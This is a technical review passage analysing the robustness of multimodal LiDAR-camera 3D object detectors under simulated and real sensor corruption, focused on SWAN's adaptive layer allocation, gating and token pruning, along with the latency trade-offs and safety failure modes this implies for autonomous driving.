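Detectors can also be compared directly by their scores on degraded data. In fog, CMT scored 58.8 NDS, which is 0.806 of its clean score of 72.9, and BEVFusion scored 53.7, which is 0.752 of its clean score of 71.4. CMT's relative resistance is 58.8 / 53.7 − 1, or about 9%. The direct comparison is safer than comparing the two ratios, because a detector's ratio can be higher simply because its clean score is lower.

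Dong and colleagues' benchmark, nuScenes-C, has 27 corruptions at five severities. It includes several that MultiCorrupt lacks, such as deformed objects, crosstalk from other LiDARs, and errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own motion. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still uses it to compare detectors.

### What static detectors lose

On nuScenes-C, BEVFusion's mAP dropped from 68.5 on clean data to an average of 61.0 on corrupted data. It ranged from 67.9 when a few points on each object were wrong to 27.6 when the vehicle's motion estimate was wrong. The software uses that estimate to line up LiDAR points measured at different moments in a scan, so an error distorts the whole scene. With the same error, the mAP of TransFusion, which starts its search for objects from the LiDAR data, fell from 66.4 to 9.0. Its NDS fell from 69.8 to 25.7,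 so it kept 37% of its NDS but only 14% of its mAP. Resistance scores based on NDS can therefore understate severe damage.

Detectors that use only cameras lost much more. BEVFormer's score fell from 41.7 to 22.8 on average, and to 15.0 with random noise in the images.

A fusion detector can also seem robust because it hardly uses one of its sensors. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that camera faults lowered TransFusion's NDS only from 70.9 to 70.1, but its cameras had added only 1.5 points. When the LiDAR failed completely, TransFusion and the two other fusion detectors in the test scored zero, as CMT did without its special training.

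Some later detectors have largely fixed that failure. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) lists nuScenes results with no LiDAR data. SparseFusion has an mAP of 0, although it was the second most robust detector on MultiCorrupt, which never removes the LiDAR entirely. MetaBEV scores 39.0, close to CMT's 38.3. MoME, a 2025 detector trained with sensor failures, sends each query to a camera, LiDAR or combined expert and reaches 42.4, or 60% of its clean score.

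When Thai and colleagues simulated crosstalk by shifting under 1% of the LiDAR points by random distances of around 3 m, MoME's mAP fell from 71.2 to 10.8. BEVFusion's mAP on the same corruption was 67.3, averaged over all severities. Such a large drop from so few shifted points might partly reflect how they reproduced MoME, but it is a good reason not to infer robustness to one fault from robustness to another.

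Damage to both sensors also reduces accuracy more than expected from the separate losses. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* reports BEVFusion's scores under heavy corruption of the LiDAR, the cameras and both. The table shows how many points of mAP BEVFusion lost from its score of 68.5 on clean data.

| Heavy corruption | LiDAR only | Cameras only | Sum of the two | Both together |
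|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5.2 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Snow | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 12.1 |
| Motion blur | 10.9 | 4.3 | 15.2 | 17.7 |

The extra loss makes sense because each sensor normally compensates for the other. A test that degrades only one sensor at a time will underestimate the effect of weather.

A perception model sometimes performs worse with a damaged sensor than without it. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), adding simulated dark images to clean LiDAR data lowered BEVFusion's NDS from 69.3 to 67.9. Partial LiDAR loss can be similarly harmful. When its LiDAR covered only 90 degrees, BEVFusion scored 16.4 mAP, less than half of what CMT scored with cameras alone.

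### Repairing features instead of moving computation

SWAN responds to poor data by changing which layers run. Thai and colleagues instead leave a trained detector unchanged and add small modules that correct its features just before fusion. For the cameras, the correction is

C′ = C + γ · R(C)

where C is the original features and R is a block of three convolutions. The scale γ, one number per feature channel, starts at zero, so the detector's output is the same as before until training begins. Training then adjusts only the added modules, using the detector's usual loss on a mixture of clean and corrupted data. The modules never receive a clean version of a frame as a target, so they learn whatever correction helps detection.

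The LiDAR module first computes several alternative versions of the features, for example from the raw points or from a range image. At each location, it gives every version a weight and adds the weighted differences from the original:

B′ = B + γ · Σ w_i · (B_i − B)

Thai and colleagues tested this with the Focals Conv-F detector on KITTI-C, Dong and colleagues' corrupted version of KITTI. Average precision for cars across 20 corruptions rose from 73.7 to 77.0, and accuracy on clean data hardly changed. The largest gains were in bad weather, where the score rose from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow and from 45.1 to 60.3 in fog. RoboFusion-L, a separately trained detector, scored much higher in snow, at 85.3, but ran at about 3 frames a second.

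The gains were much smaller on nuScenes, with MoME as the base detector. Average mAP over 21 corruptions rose from 62.2 to 63.2, mAP on clean data fell from 71.2 to 70.7, and 10 of the 21 corruptions did not improve. The relative loss from corruption shrank from 12.6% to 10.5%, but about a third of that reduction came from the lower clean score. MoME had already trained on sensor failures, so the modules' gains on KITTI may have come mostly from making up for training that the base detector there never had.

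The repair adds fairly little latency and computation. For Focals Conv-F, latency rose from 43.5 to 47.0 ms and the operation count by 8.3 GFLOPs. The camera module alone needed 2.3 GFLOPs and added no measurable time. For MoME, the two modules added 5.8 ms to a latency of 254.5 ms. The 3.5 ms increase for Focals Conv-F is about the time of one LiDAR layer in SWAN, although the timings come from different set-ups. A useful experiment would be to give a network with a tight budget either one more layer or a repair module and see which helps more.

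Repair works only if the degraded sensor still provides some information. With the LiDAR completely missing, MoME scored 42.4 without the repair modules and 42.1 with them. Repair also runs on every frame, so it doesn't free up any computation.

### Weighting sensors by reliability

Another approach is to run every part of the network and give the more reliable sensor more influence. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* first separates information that both sensors can supply, such as an object's position, from information that only one has, such as colour. Three experts then process LiDAR-centred, camera-centred and combined features, and a small network sets the weights for summing their outputs into the final features.

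In heavy fog on both sensors, this detector scored 63.9 mAP and BEVFusion scored 58.9. With only one LiDAR beam, the scores were 22.8 and 11.3. Averaged over all the corruptions, BEVFusion kept 77.4% of its clean mAP. Adding the experts without soft weighting raised that to 77.6%, the complete weighting scheme to 78.9%, and the full design, which includes the separation step, to 81.7%. The weighting therefore accounts for only part of the gain. The detector was trained only on clean data, so the weights probably don't measure corruption directly.

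Mohan (2026), in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, describes a system that estimates how uncertain each sensor's features are and reduces the influence of unreliable images. Under sensor failures, it lost 1.2 points, compared with about 5 for an earlier system, and it ran six times as fast on clean data. It was tested on 3D panoptic segmentation, which labels every 3D point and separates individual objects, so the results may not carry over to box detection.

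Both methods reduce the harm a bad sensor does to the fused features. Neither sets the number of layers to run, so a designer could combine them with a layer budget.

### A test grid

A test of an adaptive detector should vary four things: the condition, its severity, the layer budget and the hardware mode. MultiCorrupt's ten conditions at three severity levels, plus clean data, give 31 versions of the validation set. Testing each version with budgets of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 layers takes 155 runs. SWAN's full network takes about 125 ms per frame on a desktop card, or 12.5 minutes for the 6,019 validation frames, so the 155 runs would take at most about 32 hours, not counting data loading.

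If the budget is a fixed number of layers, the hardware affects only when the detection boxes arrive, so testers can measure accuracy once on a fast computer. They need to measure latency separately in each power mode, on clean and corrupted frames, because fog and lost beams change how many LiDAR cells the network has to process. L-mAP combines accuracy and latency. If a system sets its budget from the time available, slow hardware also changes which layers run. Testers can then log the chosen layers on the vehicle's computer and run the same layers on a faster one to get the boxes.

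Four baselines are needed, each for a different reason:

- The full static network shows how much accuracy the budget costs.
- An even split of the same budget shows whether the controller's choices help.
- Each sensor alone shows whether fusion does any good in that condition. If images are dark, a controller might beat an even split and still lose to the LiDAR alone.
- A smaller static network with the same latency shows whether adapting is worth the overhead. It should train at its own size and run compiled, as it would in a vehicle.

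Every system in the comparison should be tested on the same corrupted frames, with identical random noise, and trained on the same corrupted data. SWAN's controller learned from corrupted frames, so a baseline trained only on clean ones could perform worse for reasons unrelated to adaptation.

### Mixed, changing and unfamiliar corruptions

Hao, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?*, offer a template for testing mixed corruptions. They tested networks that draw road maps from sensor data on 13 combinations of corruptions, of which three damaged only the cameras, four only the LiDAR, and six both. They compared two fusion networks, which scored 74.3 and 62.5 mAP on clean data. The more accurate network kept only 41.7% of its score under corruption, while the other kept 57.1%. The combinations that damage both sensors are especially important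 for testing an adaptive detector, because its controller can't simply move layers to an undamaged sensor.

The benchmarks usually apply one condition to a whole drive, but a real vehicle can enter a tunnel or get mud on its lens mid-drive. A tester can start a corruption partway through a 20-second scene and measure how long the controller takes to change its allocation. Recovery can also take time. For example, a detector that merges ten LiDAR scans, taken 20 times a second, still has some damaged points for almost half a second after the fault ends. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* froze frames at random or in unbroken runs, and in both cases accuracy fell in proportion to the share of frozen frames. Average accuracy therefore hardly reflects how long a fault lasts, but the length of a fault would strongly affect a tracker that deletes unseen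 objects after a second.

Tests should include some corruptions that are absent from training, because SWAN's controller learns to recognize labelled corruption types and nobody can list every fault a vehicle will meet. The simplest method is to leave one type out of training, test on it, and repeat for each type. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* uses a similar layout for one experiment, a matrix with pretraining noise on one axis and test corruptions on the other.

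The evidence is mixed on whether robustness to one kind of corruption carries over to others. In the 2022 benchmark, retraining the MVX-Net detector on corrupted data raised its average mAP under camera faults from 44.3 to 49.1 but lowered it under LiDAR faults from 26.4 to 24.6. *DriveFlow* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with camera-only detectors. It used an image generator to add snow to training images while keeping the objects in place. Training on the snow images alone raised mAP by 14.5 points on KITTI-C, which contains many other corruptions. A leave-one-out test would show which result an adaptive detector resembles.

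### Limits of simulated corruption

A model's scores can differ between benchmarks that simulate the same weather. BEVFusion kept 96% of its clean NDS in snow on nuScenes-C and 77% on MultiCorrupt. In fog, it kept 88% on nuScenes-C and 75% on MultiCorrupt. Part of the difference comes from severity. The strongest fog in both benchmarks has a visibility of about 50 m, but the lightest has a visibility of about 600 m in nuScenes-C and about 300 m in MultiCorrupt. A fog score therefore means little unless the reader knows the severity and the simulator.

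Simulated rain also differs from real rain. The camera-only BEVFormer scored 25.0 mAP in nuScenes-C's simulated rain and 44.0 on the rainy frames of nuScenes, while BEVFusion scored 66.1 and 68.7. Dong and colleagues attribute the larger gap for cameras to the difficulty of synthesizing realistic images, though the mild rain in nuScenes must explain some of it. Adding noise to a daytime image to simulate darkness doesn't produce headlight glare or lit windows. Simulation is a good way to compare networks under controlled degradation, but it cannot predict accuracy on a particular night, so the grid also needs real recordings, even if they cover only a few conditions.

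### Objects that nobody could see

Benchmarks normally keep the clean labels when they corrupt the data, because a sensor fault doesn't move the objects. The score therefore includes objects that no network could find. Dong and colleagues chose severities at which people could still detect the objects, except where the corruption deletes whole areas of LiDAR points. They considered removing labels for invisible objects but kept the labels because a fusion detector may still find those objects with the cameras.

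Including objects that the sensors can't detect makes cutting layers look safer than it is. Suppose heavy fog hides half of the cars from both sensors, and the full network finds 80% of the visible cars while the reduced one finds 70%. Recall over all cars is then 40% and 35%, so a 10-point loss looks like 5. A second score that covers only objects with some evidence left in the sensor data would correct this. The criterion could be a minimum number of points inside the true box for LiDAR, and a minimum contrast calculated from the fog formula for cameras. The score over all objects is still necessary, because a hidden pedestrian is as much at risk as a visible one.

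Labels for real recordings can miss objects that are present, which also made CADENet's extra boxes hard to judge. If a network correctly finds an unlabelled cyclist in the dark, the detection counts as false, which can bias a comparison against the network that recovers the most from poor data. Reviewers could check every network's unmatched boxes without knowing which network drew them. Neighbouring frames would help, because a cyclist who is invisible at 40 m may be obvious two seconds later at 15 m.

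## What layer allocation saves and what it loses

SWAN is the only system described so far that divides a fixed number of layers between camera and LiDAR on driving data, so its results are the most direct test of the idea. Wu and colleagues used MultiCorrupt's tools to damage clear, dry frames from nuScenes in five ways. Two damaged the LiDAR, by removing beams or adding motion blur, and three damaged the cameras, with fog, motion blur or darkness. The other sensor stayed clean in every condition.

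Three versions of the network were tested at budgets of 16, 8, 6 and 4 layers out of 20. The first has only the controller, the second adds SkipGate, and the third, which is the full system, also prunes tokens before the detection head.

SWAN's main results don't include scores for undamaged frames, which make up most of ordinary driving. The closest comparison is CMT, which scored 70.3 mAP and 72.9 NDS on clean data. Yan and colleagues' LiDAR-only version scored 62.4 and 68.6. CMT uses different backbones, so these scores are only a rough guide to how SWAN's network might perform on undamaged frames.

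### Most of the time saved comes from pruning tokens

The table shows what each part of SWAN saves on an RTX 4090. Latencies are medians, averaged over the five conditions.

| Version | Budget of 16 layers | Budget of 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Full network, all 20 layers | 651.0 GFLOPs, 124.8 ms | 651.0 GFLOPs, 124.8 ms |
| Controller only | 597.6 GFLOPs, 121.6 ms | 358.9 GFLOPs, 103.7 ms |
| Controller and SkipGate | 455.7 GFLOPs, 116.2 ms | 358.9 GFLOPs, 104.3 ms |
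| Full system, with token pruning | 428.4 GFLOPs, 83.4 ms | 331.4 GFLOPs, 72.2 ms |

With a budget of 4 layers instead of 20, the full system does 49% less arithmetic than the full network and takes 42% less time. Running fewer layers saves 292 GFLOPs and 21 ms, and pruning tokens saves another 27 GFLOPs and 32 ms. Running fewer layers therefore accounts for over 90% of the arithmetic saved, but pruning accounts for about 60% of the time saved.

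At a budget of 16, SkipGate removes 142 GFLOPs but saves only 5 ms, because the gates add their own delay and most of the layers they skip are fast camera layers.

Pruning saves 32 to 33 ms at all four layer budgets, so it would probably save about as much on the full network, which would then take roughly 93 ms. This is an estimate because Wu and colleagues added the three parts in a fixed order and did not test pruning alone. If it is right, layer allocation accounts for about 20 of the 53 ms saved at a budget of 4.

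To save time on this hardware, a designer should prune tokens first and cut layers only if the network is still too slow. The full system takes 83 ms with 16 layers. The controller alone takes 104 ms with 4 layers and has a lower mAP in all five conditions, by 0.7 points with blurred cameras and by 13 points with blurred LiDAR. However, the 16-layer system needs 19% more arithmetic, which may use more energy.

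This advice may not hold for other detectors. *SparseVoxFormer* found computation in this type of head to be almost proportional to the number of tokens, but *SToRe3D* (2026), a study of pruning in a camera-only 3D detector, found that running time depended much more on the number of object queries. In its baseline, which had 127,500 image tokens and 900 queries, the decoder's running time had an estimated sensitivity of about 7% to the number of image tokens and about 50% to the number of queries. Dropping image tokens in that detector mainly shortens the backbone's running time, because the tokens are removed before the backbone processes them. SWAN drops tokens after the backbones, so its largest saving would shrink with a decoder of that kind. SWAN also leaves the number of queries unchanged. Reducing it may save more, but nobody has tried this on SWAN.

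### The loss depends on which sensor is damaged

The next table gives the mAP of the controller-only version, which isolates the effect of running fewer layers.

| Damage | 16 layers | 8 layers | 6 layers | 4 layers | Lost from 16 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera fog | 60.6 | 56.7 | 54.7 | 55.8 | 4.8 |
| Camera blur | 60.6 | 56.8 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 4.1 |
| Darkness | 60.5 | 57.8 | 55.8 | 56.1 | 4.4 |
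| LiDAR blur | 57.3 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 15.3 |
| LiDAR beam loss | 27.7 | 26.1 | 22.6 | 16.1 | 11.6 |

With damaged cameras, cutting from 16 layers to 4 lowers the score by 4 to 5 points. With damaged LiDAR, the drop is 12 to 15 points, or 27% of the score for blur and 42% for beam loss. The likely reason for the difference is that a few layers are enough to process clean LiDAR data, and damaged cameras add little to it. When the LiDAR is damaged, the network needs depth from its degraded points and object detail from the cameras, and 4 layers cannot extract both.

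Wu and colleagues report a FLOP reduction of up to 49% with "minimal degradation", but the 49% applies only at a budget of 4 layers. Their supporting example is camera blur, one of the three conditions where SWAN does best. There, the full system at that budget scored 2.7 NDS and 5.4 mAP below the full network, a loss of about 9% in mAP. With blurred LiDAR, the full system dropped from 55.2 mAP at 16 layers to 44.0 at 4. "Minimal" fairly describes the loss in NDS when the cameras are degraded, but not the losses in either LiDAR condition.

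The choice of reference also makes the result look better. The same comparison includes BEVFusion, a static detector that uses slightly less computation than SWAN's full network. With blurred cameras, BEVFusion scored 69.5 NDS and 64.9 mAP, and SWAN at 4 layers scored 4.5 NDS and 9 mAP lower. BEVFusion loses this advantage when the LiDAR is damaged. With blurred LiDAR, it scored 53.6 mAP, while SWAN with its controller at 16 layers scored 57.3.

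Beam loss is the worst case. PETR, which uses only cameras, scored 32.6 mAP there, higher than the controller-only version at any of the four budgets, and took 44 ms. The controller at 16 layers scored higher on NDS, 41.0 to 35.2, probably because even sparse LiDAR points help with position and velocity. PETR does much more arithmetic than SWAN, so it may be no better on a small computer, but the comparison suggests that a vehicle with four LiDAR beams left might detect more objects with a good camera detector than with this fused one.

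The collapse may be partly due to a severe test. In Beemelmanns and colleagues' benchmark, CMT still averaged about 57 NDS under beam loss across the three severity levels. The SWAN paper does not name a severity level. A score of 41 with 16 of 20 layers running suggests either that the test used only the hardest level or that SWAN's smaller backbones are less robust than CMT's.

### Where the controller helps

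Under beam loss at a budget of 4, the even split scored 3.88 mAP and the controller 16.12. The even split is close to useless in that condition. The controller recovers a good deal of the lost accuracy, but 16 mAP is still very low for a driving detector.

With blurred cameras, the even split, ADMN and two versions of SWAN had these NDS scores:

| Budget | Even split | ADMN | SWAN, controller only | SWAN, full system |
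|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 67.21 | 67.28 | 67.31 | 64.95 |
| 8 layers | 64.39 | 65.69 | 64.83 | 64.20 |
| 6 layers | 61.73 | 62.94 | 64.55 | 64.36 |
| 4 layers | 57.71 | 60.55 | 64.77 | 64.95 |

The controller beats the even split by 7.1 points at 4 layers, 2.8 at 6, 0.4 at 8 and 0.1 at 16. An even split of 8 layers gives the LiDAR four, which seems to be about as many as it needs here. Choosing layers by sensor quality is therefore worthwhile only when the computer can run fewer than about 8 of the 20 layers, at least in this condition. With more capacity, a fixed split does nearly as well and needs no training.

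The full system scored the same at 4 layers as at 16. With blurred cameras, the extra 12 layers of budget added 11 ms of latency and 1.3 points of mAP but did not improve NDS.

ADMN's controller did better than the even split at every budget, and at 8 layers it beat SWAN's by 0.9 points. SWAN's did better only at 6 and 4 layers. Wu and colleagues credit this advantage to NeuralSort, the training method that gives the controller the number of layers that may run, but part of the gap has a simpler explanation. At a budget of 4, ADMN can allocate only two layers because the other two are always on, and one of those goes to a blurred camera, while SWAN can give all four to the LiDAR. Testing ADMN without the fixed layers, or SWAN with them, would separate the two effects, but the comparison includes neither.

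The differences of under a point in this table are also hard to interpret because each number seems to come from a single training run. In their earlier paper on ADMN, Wu and colleagues trained each controller three times from different random starting points. With 6 layers and noise at a few fixed levels, the three runs had errors of 47.3, 52.0 and 56.1 cm in locating the car. Controllers for a driving network might vary less, but nobody has reported how much they vary.

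### What the controller and the gates learned

In darkness the controller gives most of a small budget to the LiDAR, as a person would. It favors the LiDAR even when only the LiDAR is blurred, which Wu and colleagues present as a strength of learning from data instead of from human assumptions about which sensor is better. CMT's results also give reason to expect this preference, since LiDAR alone scores far higher than cameras alone on clean data and must degrade a lot before it becomes the weaker sensor.

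However, SWAN's controller does not always choose the best available allocation. In all three camera conditions, its mAP was 0.3 to 1.1 points lower with 6 layers than with 4. A perfect controller that could leave layers unused would never do worse with a larger budget, but SWAN's has to use them all, and layers used on a damaged image apparently lower its accuracy slightly.

SkipGate partly corrects this. At a budget of 6, adding the gates raised mAP by 1.1 points in fog, 1.3 with blurred cameras and 1.8 in darkness, while reducing the amount of arithmetic. In fog, the resulting NDS and mAP were identical to those at a budget of 4, so the gates probably reduced the allocation to the same four layers.

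The same gates reduced accuracy when the LiDAR was blurred. At a budget of 6 layers, they lowered mAP from 45.2 to 42.0, the same as with 4 layers, because they skipped the two extra layers in the condition where extra layers help most. The penalty used to train the gates falls by the same amount for every skipped layer, and here that reduction seems to have outweighed the three-point loss in mAP.

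With a budget of 16 layers, the gates keep as few as 6 in camera fog and as many as 15 with blurred LiDAR. This matches the accuracy results, since the layers matter when LiDAR is damaged. But in the three camera conditions, the gates lowered mAP by 2.0 to 2.5 points at this budget, and pruning lowered it by another 0.7 to 1.3. Together, these losses account for most of the gap between the full system at 16 layers and the full network.

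Pruning unexpectedly raised mAP from 41.9 to 44.0 with blurred LiDAR and 4 layers. The pruning stage also retrains the detection head, which may have learned to cope with the poor features that a shallow backbone produces. Retraining the head for low budgets without pruning might give a similar gain.

### On a Jetson Orin

SkipGate can reduce latency more on a slower computer than it did in the desktop tests. Wu and colleagues ran SWAN on a Jetson Orin with fogged camera images and compared it with the even split in three power modes. With the controller and gates, latency was 7.4% lower in the unrestricted mode, 9.9% lower at 50 W and 16.5% lower at 30 W. With token pruning as well, latency fell by more than 50%.

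The saving grows as power falls because the gates' overhead matters less when each layer takes longer. This is useful in a vehicle, where heat or a low battery can slow the computer.

The gates also skip the most layers in fog, so these percentages are probably close to the best case. With blurred LiDAR, which the Orin test did not include, the gates keep up to 15 of 16 layers and could save almost nothing.

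The absolute times matter more for driving. According to the paper, SkipGate saves over 100 ms on the Orin. Even if this figure comes from the 30 W mode, where the percentage saving was largest, the even split would take more than 600 ms there. Halving that leaves about 300 ms, so SWAN is still some way from the 100 ms limit that many studies use, and further from keeping up with a LiDAR that scans every 50 ms.

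Other detectors slow down just as much on this hardware. In *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested StreamPETR, a camera-only detector that carries information about objects from one frame to the next. It ran at 26.1 frames a second on an RTX 3090 and 2.1 on a Jetson AGX Orin. They scored the boxes against where objects were at the time of use, and mAP fell from 39.1 on the RTX 3090 to 29.9 on the Orin.

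Peng and colleagues recovered more than half of that loss without making the network faster. Their version predicts each object's path over the coming delay and corrects the boxes as time passes. It ran at 1.8 frames a second, slightly slower than StreamPETR, and scored 35.3. A version that they sped up to 3.4 frames a second with TensorRT scored 33.4. SWAN's latency was measured on Orin without any such score, so it is unclear how much accuracy the shorter delay would regain, or whether forecasting would regain more.

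### Real rain and darkness

SWAN's gates learned a behavior from simulated damage that failed on real data. Wu and colleagues built the simulated conditions without the rainy and night-time frames of nuScenes, which they kept as a separate test. SWAN's training included simulated darkness but no rain of any kind.

At small budgets, SWAN scored higher than the even split on these frames. This is good evidence for the controller, because both the type of damage and the move from simulation to real images were new to it.

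At larger budgets, accuracy was low because SkipGate skipped far too many layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on heavily corrupted simulated frames taught the gates to drop layers aggressively. Real nuScenes rain is often mild. In Dong and colleagues' tests, BEVFusion scored about the same in this rain as on the whole validation set, so the camera images still contained plenty of useful information when the gates stopped processing them.

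Retraining the gates and the token pruning on rainy and dark frames from the nuScenes training set made the network run more layers, and its scores recovered. But the retraining data came from the same cars, cities and kinds of weather as the test data, so the result shows only that the design can work in real conditions for which it has labelled examples. A new kind of weather could make the network run too few layers again, and the only sign would be unusually low computation, which also occurs on easy frames.

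A wrong estimate of sensor quality can do more harm in the gates than in the controller. With a wrong estimate, the controller still runs the full budget and usually gives each backbone some layers, whereas a gate reduces the computation itself. Until engineers have tested the gates on real data from the conditions a vehicle will meet, it would be safer to run the controller and pruning without them. This would give up a saving of only about 5 ms on a desktop card at a budget of 16, but a larger one on an Orin.

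### Results that are missing

The published scores are averages over ten classes and all distances. Wu and colleagues report neither per-class scores nor recall at a confidence threshold, so readers cannot tell whether a loss of 5.4 mAP is spread evenly across classes or falls mostly on pedestrians and bicycles.

Detection range matters for a similar reason. At 72 km/h, the 53 ms that the full system saves on the desktop card at a budget of 4 offsets only about a metre of lost range. On an Orin, the time saved is several times larger and could offset a proportionally larger loss. The results do not include detection range at any budget.

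The latencies are medians, which don't show how long the slowest frames take. For *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) ran a small image network 100,000 times on the same input and compared the slowest run with the median. The slowest run took 2.75 times as long as the median on an idle RTX 4090, and 1.1 to 4.4 times as long on a Jetson Orin NX, depending on the power mode and the run. If SWAN had the same ratio as the small network on the 4090, its slowest run at a budget of 4 would take about 200 ms, compared with a median of 72 ms. SWAN's ratio may be lower, because a brief interruption adds proportionally less to a longer computation.

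SWAN's latency has a further source of variation, because its gates and pruning change the amount of computation from frame to frame. Que and colleagues also timed three networks that map which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. The standard deviation was 27.5% of mean latency for one whose computation changes with the input, and 1.1% for another that also skips empty space but always processes the same number of queries. In two example scenes with blurred LiDAR, SWAN kept 38.5% of the LiDAR tokens and 44.1% of the camera tokens in an ordinary street, and 31.7% and 38.2% in a nearly empty one. Its slow frames are therefore likely to be the busy ones.

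No test damaged both sensors at once. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six fusion detectors on 16 kinds of damage, six of which pair a camera fault with a LiDAR fault. Dropped camera images or missing LiDAR echoes alone did little harm, but together they weakened the detectors substantially. CMT was the most robust of the six, which is encouraging for a network built on its design, but SWAN's controller learned only from frames with one labelled fault each.

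SWAN's fog results show the problem most clearly, because real fog always affects both sensors. According to *FogDrive*, fog weakens a LiDAR pulse by a factor of exp(−2αR) over a distance R, where α measures the fog's density and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. In fog with a visibility of 50 m, α is 0.06 per metre, so an echo from a car 25 m away returns with 5% of its clear-air strength, while the camera image keeps about 22% of the car's contrast. A powerful LiDAR may still register the weaker echo, but LiDAR does not stay intact in dense fog. The gates run only 6 of 16 layers in fog, which relies on an intact LiDAR scan. In real fog, those 6 layers would process a scan with many distant points missing.

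Wu and colleagues did not connect SWAN to a planner, so there is no evidence of how any of these budgets affects braking or collisions. Running a planning test like Tanaka and colleagues' on SWAN's boxes at 4, 8 and 16 layers, with each set delivered after its measured delay, would show whether the time saved is worth the objects lost.

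## When computing less is unsafe

The evidence on when a detector can safely compute less is indirect. Some of it supports cutting computation when sensor data is poor, and some supports adding more.

### Less or more

Processing data from an uninformative sensor achieves little. In *FUSIONSENSE*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognize vehicles in a drone's colour images and depth maps, then replaced one input with zeros and ran the network again. They labelled the input as safe to drop if the output stayed the same, and trained small classifiers next to the sensors to predict that label. With 30% of the data dropped, this system lost 92% less accuracy than one that filtered each sensor independently.

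Computing less also makes detections arrive sooner. In Weng and Yun's simulated drives, collisions jumped once the added delay reached 150 ms, so a network close to that point would gain a lot from cutting the delay slightly.

Degraded frames are often the hardest. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) compared weather factors and found that dense fog and a low sun disturbed detection most, especially together. Bad weather also reduces grip. *VLM-CASE* (2026), which covers safety margins that adapt to conditions, describes the combined loss of information and physical capability as a main barrier to automated driving outside fair weather. With a 30 m detection range, a wet road and a half-second reaction time, the safe-speed equation shows that 3 m of extra range raises the safe speed about four times as much as reacting 50 ms sooner.

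In EcoFusion, scenes with fog and snow needed a suitable combination of sensors, which was not always the one that took the most computation. Early fusion did badly in those scenes, but the learned gate that Malawade and colleagues tested had about the same loss as late fusion in every type of scene and used 44% less energy on average. Their rule gate used 5% more energy than late fusion in fog and snow, but engineers wrote its rules by hand, so this seems to be weak evidence that those scenes need more computation.

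The two positions are compatible if computation moves between sensors while the total stays the same or rises. Suppose a budget of eight layers gives four to each sensor by day. At night, a controller could run one camera layer and seven LiDAR layers. On SWAN's desktop timings, the night allocation takes about 20 ms, compared with 15 ms by day, because LiDAR layers are slower. Cutting the total is safe only if the missing layers would have added nothing, and most of the following failures happen when a system cuts layers without good evidence of that.

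### The quality estimate is wrong

A gate learns to judge sensor quality from a limited set of conditions. *VLMFusionOcc3D* (2026), a system that predicts which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, trains its gate on true weather labels. Its example descriptions cover clear and rainy days and nights. Fog, snow and a muddy lens match none of them, but the gate's softmax still produces sensor weights that add up to 1, so its output looks normal.

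A gate can also learn something false from simulated data. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) notes that weather in the CARLA simulator mainly affects the camera and leaves LiDAR and radar close to ideal. A gate trained on that data would learn that LiDAR works perfectly in fog. The paper's experiments add a physical model that shortens the LiDAR's range. SWAN's training has the same problem because its simulated fog degrades only the images.

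Montello and colleagues warn that a gate can become miscalibrated in unfamiliar conditions and pass corrupted data into the network. SWAN's gates made the opposite error in real rain and darkness, skipping too many layers even though the images were still useful.

This failure is hard to notice while driving. Warning signs include a quality estimate that jumps between corruption types from frame to frame and one that conflicts with outside information, such as a "clear" reading while the wipers are running.

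One safeguard is to stop skipping layers when the estimate of sensor quality is uncertain. SWAN's controller is already trained with a classifier that identifies the type of corruption. If the classifier's highest probability fell below a threshold, the system could ignore the gates and run every layer in the budget. At a budget of 16, this would add about 142 GFLOPs and 5 ms to each affected frame on a desktop card. If one frame in ten triggered the safeguard, the average would rise by only about 14 GFLOPs per frame. But during an hour of unfamiliar weather, almost every frame might trigger it, which would remove nearly all of the saving.

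A classifier can also be confidently wrong about data unlike anything in its training. A second check could compare the controller's quality vector with those from training and treat the input as uncertain if the vector is far from them, even when the classifier is confident. The thresholds for both checks need tuning on corruptions left out of training.

The fallback also needs testing. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) describes an object detector with two inputs. When one input is blank, the fusion step moves towards a plain average of the surviving sensor's features and zeros, which is a half-strength copy of those features. The router sends about 62% of its weight to an expert meant for recovery. The paper claims only that the calculation stays valid, not that detection is good.

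### The gate drifts towards one sensor

Training can lock a gate into one choice. If one branch starts slightly better, the gate selects it more often, so it receives more training and improves further. *Rethinking Gating Mechanism in Sparse MoE* (2025) attributes this kind of collapse to the sharpness of softmax and selects experts by a separate confidence measure instead. With two branches and a score difference of 5, softmax gives one branch 99.3% of the weight, so the other receives under 1% of the training signal and has little chance to catch up.

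When a router favours one sensor, it is usually the one that supplies the most data. Montello and colleagues give the example of a router that favours the colour camera during training until the system effectively becomes a camera-only network. It would do well on ordinary test data but fail at night.

The symptom of drift is an allocation that hardly changes with conditions, so a test should report the share of layers each sensor receives in every condition. A constant preference for one sensor doesn't prove drift, though. SWAN's controller still gave the LiDAR more layers when only the LiDAR was blurred, and under a tight budget this scored better than an equal split. Running the same frames with a different allocation and comparing the scores would show whether a preference is justified.

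A minimum share for each sensor prevents the most extreme drift. During training, it can be a floor on the weights, such as the one-tenth share that Li, Li and colleagues used for their LiDAR-radar router. This adds no computation while driving. A minimum number of layers for each sensor does add computation, and at small budgets it takes layers away from the better sensor. This probably explains part of why ADMN does worse than SWAN with blurred cameras.

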